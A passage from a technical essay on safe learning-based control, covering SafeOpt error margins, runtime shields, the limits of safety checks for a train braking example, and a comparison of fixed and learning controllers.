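Methods based on Gaussian processes have a similar problem. SafeOpt algorithms tune a controller on the running plant and try only settings they predict to be safe. To allow for error, they subtract a multiple of the Gaussian process's standard deviation from its prediction. The theory gives a formula for this multiple, but *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reports that implementations usually use a constant such as 2 instead, so the safety guarantee no longer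 holds.

The formula is also hard to apply because it needs an upper bound on the function's norm, which grows as the function varies more strongly. According to Fiedler and colleagues, engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from the knowledge they usually have. In numerical experiments, bounds that were too low led to significant safety violations. The longer study *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that numerical methods generally produce lower bounds on the norm, but safety requires an upper bound. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that picking a fixed value in practice leaves the algorithm without a formal guarantee.

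Fiedler and colleagues propose relying only on bounded noise and a limit on how fast the function can change, like the 0.02 for the train. Engineers can sometimes derive such a limit from physics or a detailed simulation, but must judge case by case whether it is justified. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that both limits are unknown in practice, and that estimating the rate of change is about as hard as estimating the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and proves the resulting algorithm safe. However, the two train models show that any such proof must assume something about the function beyond the data.

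People can debate a limit on the rate of change more easily than a function norm because its meaning is more direct. A brake engineer can judge whether 0.02 is plausible and run a test at 25 m/s. Assumed limits remain common in recent work on adaptive safety. For example, *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) gives an explicit formula for how strongly the controller must adapt, which uses an assumed bound on the unknown parameters as one of its inputs.

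### What a safety check leaves out

A train that never leaves the station satisfies the requirement never to pass the limit. Reaching the next station is a goal with no deadline, so no finite record can show that the train has failed, since it might still arrive later. Engineers can turn the goal into a safety property by adding a deadline, such as arriving within 40 minutes. But the shield's guarantee then depends on a proof that the train can always still meet the deadline, and no such proof is possible if the track can be blocked.

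The check also does not assess reward. Models built for safety proofs usually describe what may happen without specifying which permitted action is best. The learner has to find the best action, and the proof does not guarantee that it will. A policy that alternates between hard braking and hard acceleration can pass every check while wasting energy and jolting passengers.

A proof can also be correct but establish the wrong requirement. Suppose the specification includes the limit at the end of the line but omits a curve where trains must slow to 15 m/s. A train could take the curve at 25 m/s and derail, having passed every check up to that point. Runtime data cannot reveal this mistake because the monitor compares the train only with the specification. People have to find it by reviewing the requirements and trying them on concrete cases.

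Omissions in the model can be just as easy to miss. Feng and colleagues' simplest train model describes motion only while the speed is zero or more, so it leaves out a train rolling backwards down a slope. A train that rolls back still meets the requirement to stay short of the limit, but it could hit a train behind it.

Perception errors can hide a danger completely. If a camera fails to detect a person on the track, the measured state does not include that person. The shield then approves acceleration, and its calculation is correct for the empty track the software recorded.

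The checker may also be faulty. An error could enter through the braking test that Feng and colleagues printed or the monitors that Fulton and Platzer translated by hand. The train's proof also assumes a new command at least once per second. Under the engineers' initial bounds, the shield accepts strong acceleration at 20 m/s when the limit is 556 m away. If a computer fault then delays the next command by two seconds, the train could need 674 m to stop and pass the limit at almost 10 m/s. This could happen even with every formula correct, because the proof does not cover a three-second cycle.

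### Comparison with offline model checking

| | Offline model checking | Parametric proof with online bounds | Online prediction | Detection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The plant model and the policy | The equations, the invariant and the fallback | The model class, the fallback and the region where it works | The description of normal behaviour and the alarm threshold |
| What is learned | Nothing | Bounds on the unknown quantities | The plant model and its error | Sometimes a current model for comparison |
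| Strength of guarantee | Covers every run of the model, at all times | Holds at all times, with a stated probability | Holds up to the end of the prediction, or longer if the fallback works from there | Does not prevent violations; can limit false alarms and delay |
| Main premise | The model covers the real plant, and the policy does not change | The equations are right, and the unknowns stay within their bounds | The error bounds hold in every predicted state | Enough time remains after the alarm |
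| Typical failure | The learner changes the policy, or the plant leaves the model | A sudden change makes a tightened bound false | The prediction is late, too cautious or too confident | The alarm comes after the last chance to act |

Offline model checking can verify some properties that a shield cannot. For example, given a finite model and a fixed policy, it can check that the train eventually arrives by searching the whole model for loops in which the train never gets there.

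Feng and colleagues note that computing results offline for every possible model would make an already demanding computation much larger. They also note that most online methods look only a limited time ahead and give up precision or generality to gain speed.

One exception is *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), which proves safety at all times for uncertain nonlinear plants. Its controller always follows a plan that is safe for every model still considered possible, and collects data where the models' predictions differ most. The proof requires several assumptions and a region that is safe under all the models.

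### Combining offline and online work, or doing without learning

The argument for combining offline proofs with measurements is that a proof can cover all future time but can't account for how the brakes perform today. Measurements provide that information, but alone they can't prove that every future state will be safe. In *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, Lopez and Slotine (2022) prepare a family of barrier functions before deployment, one for every possible model, each describing a safe region. During operation, the current parameter estimate determines which one to use.

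This combination can be unsafe because a new estimate can move the region's boundary so that the machine is left outside it. Feng and colleagues rule this out with their proof obligation on tighter bounds, while Lopez and Slotine adjust how fast the estimate adapts.

Learning saves the train about 11 seconds per stop. A fixed controller that relies on only 0.4 m/s² of braking takes 50 seconds to cover the last 500 m from 20 m/s. A shield that has learned to rely on 0.7 m/s² takes 39.3 seconds, close to the 37.5 seconds possible with full knowledge of the brakes. On a metro line with 30 stops, this saves more than five minutes per trip. On an intercity service with three stops, it saves about half a minute, which may not justify an estimator, a safety budget and the work of certifying both.

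A fixed controller also has fewer premises that can fail. It still needs correct limits on the plant, but it never replaces them with tighter ones that a wet rail could make false. A fixed rule can even cope with an unknown direction. In the example with b = 2 or −2, start at x = −3 and always use the same rule:

- at x = −4, choose u = 0
- at x = −3, choose u = 1
- at x = −2, −1 or 0, choose u = −1

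Under the fixed rule, the state cycles through −3, 0, −1 and −2 if b = 2, and alternates between −3 and −4 if b = −2. Both plants stay safe forever without the controller estimating b. If staying close to 0 earns more reward, learning does better. A controller that knows b can alternate between −1 and 0, for an average state of −0.5, while the fixed rule averages −1.5 when b = 2 and −3.5 when b = −2.

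Which approach is safer depends on what goes wrong. Suppose b = −2 and an unexpected disturbance moves the state from −3 to −2. The fixed rule then chooses u = −1, which moves the plant to 1, while a controller that has learned b chooses u = 1, which returns it to −3. If instead there is no disturbance but b changes from −2 to 2, the fixed rule keeps the plant safe. The learning controller is working close to the limit with an outdated value of b, so its next input sends the plant to 3.
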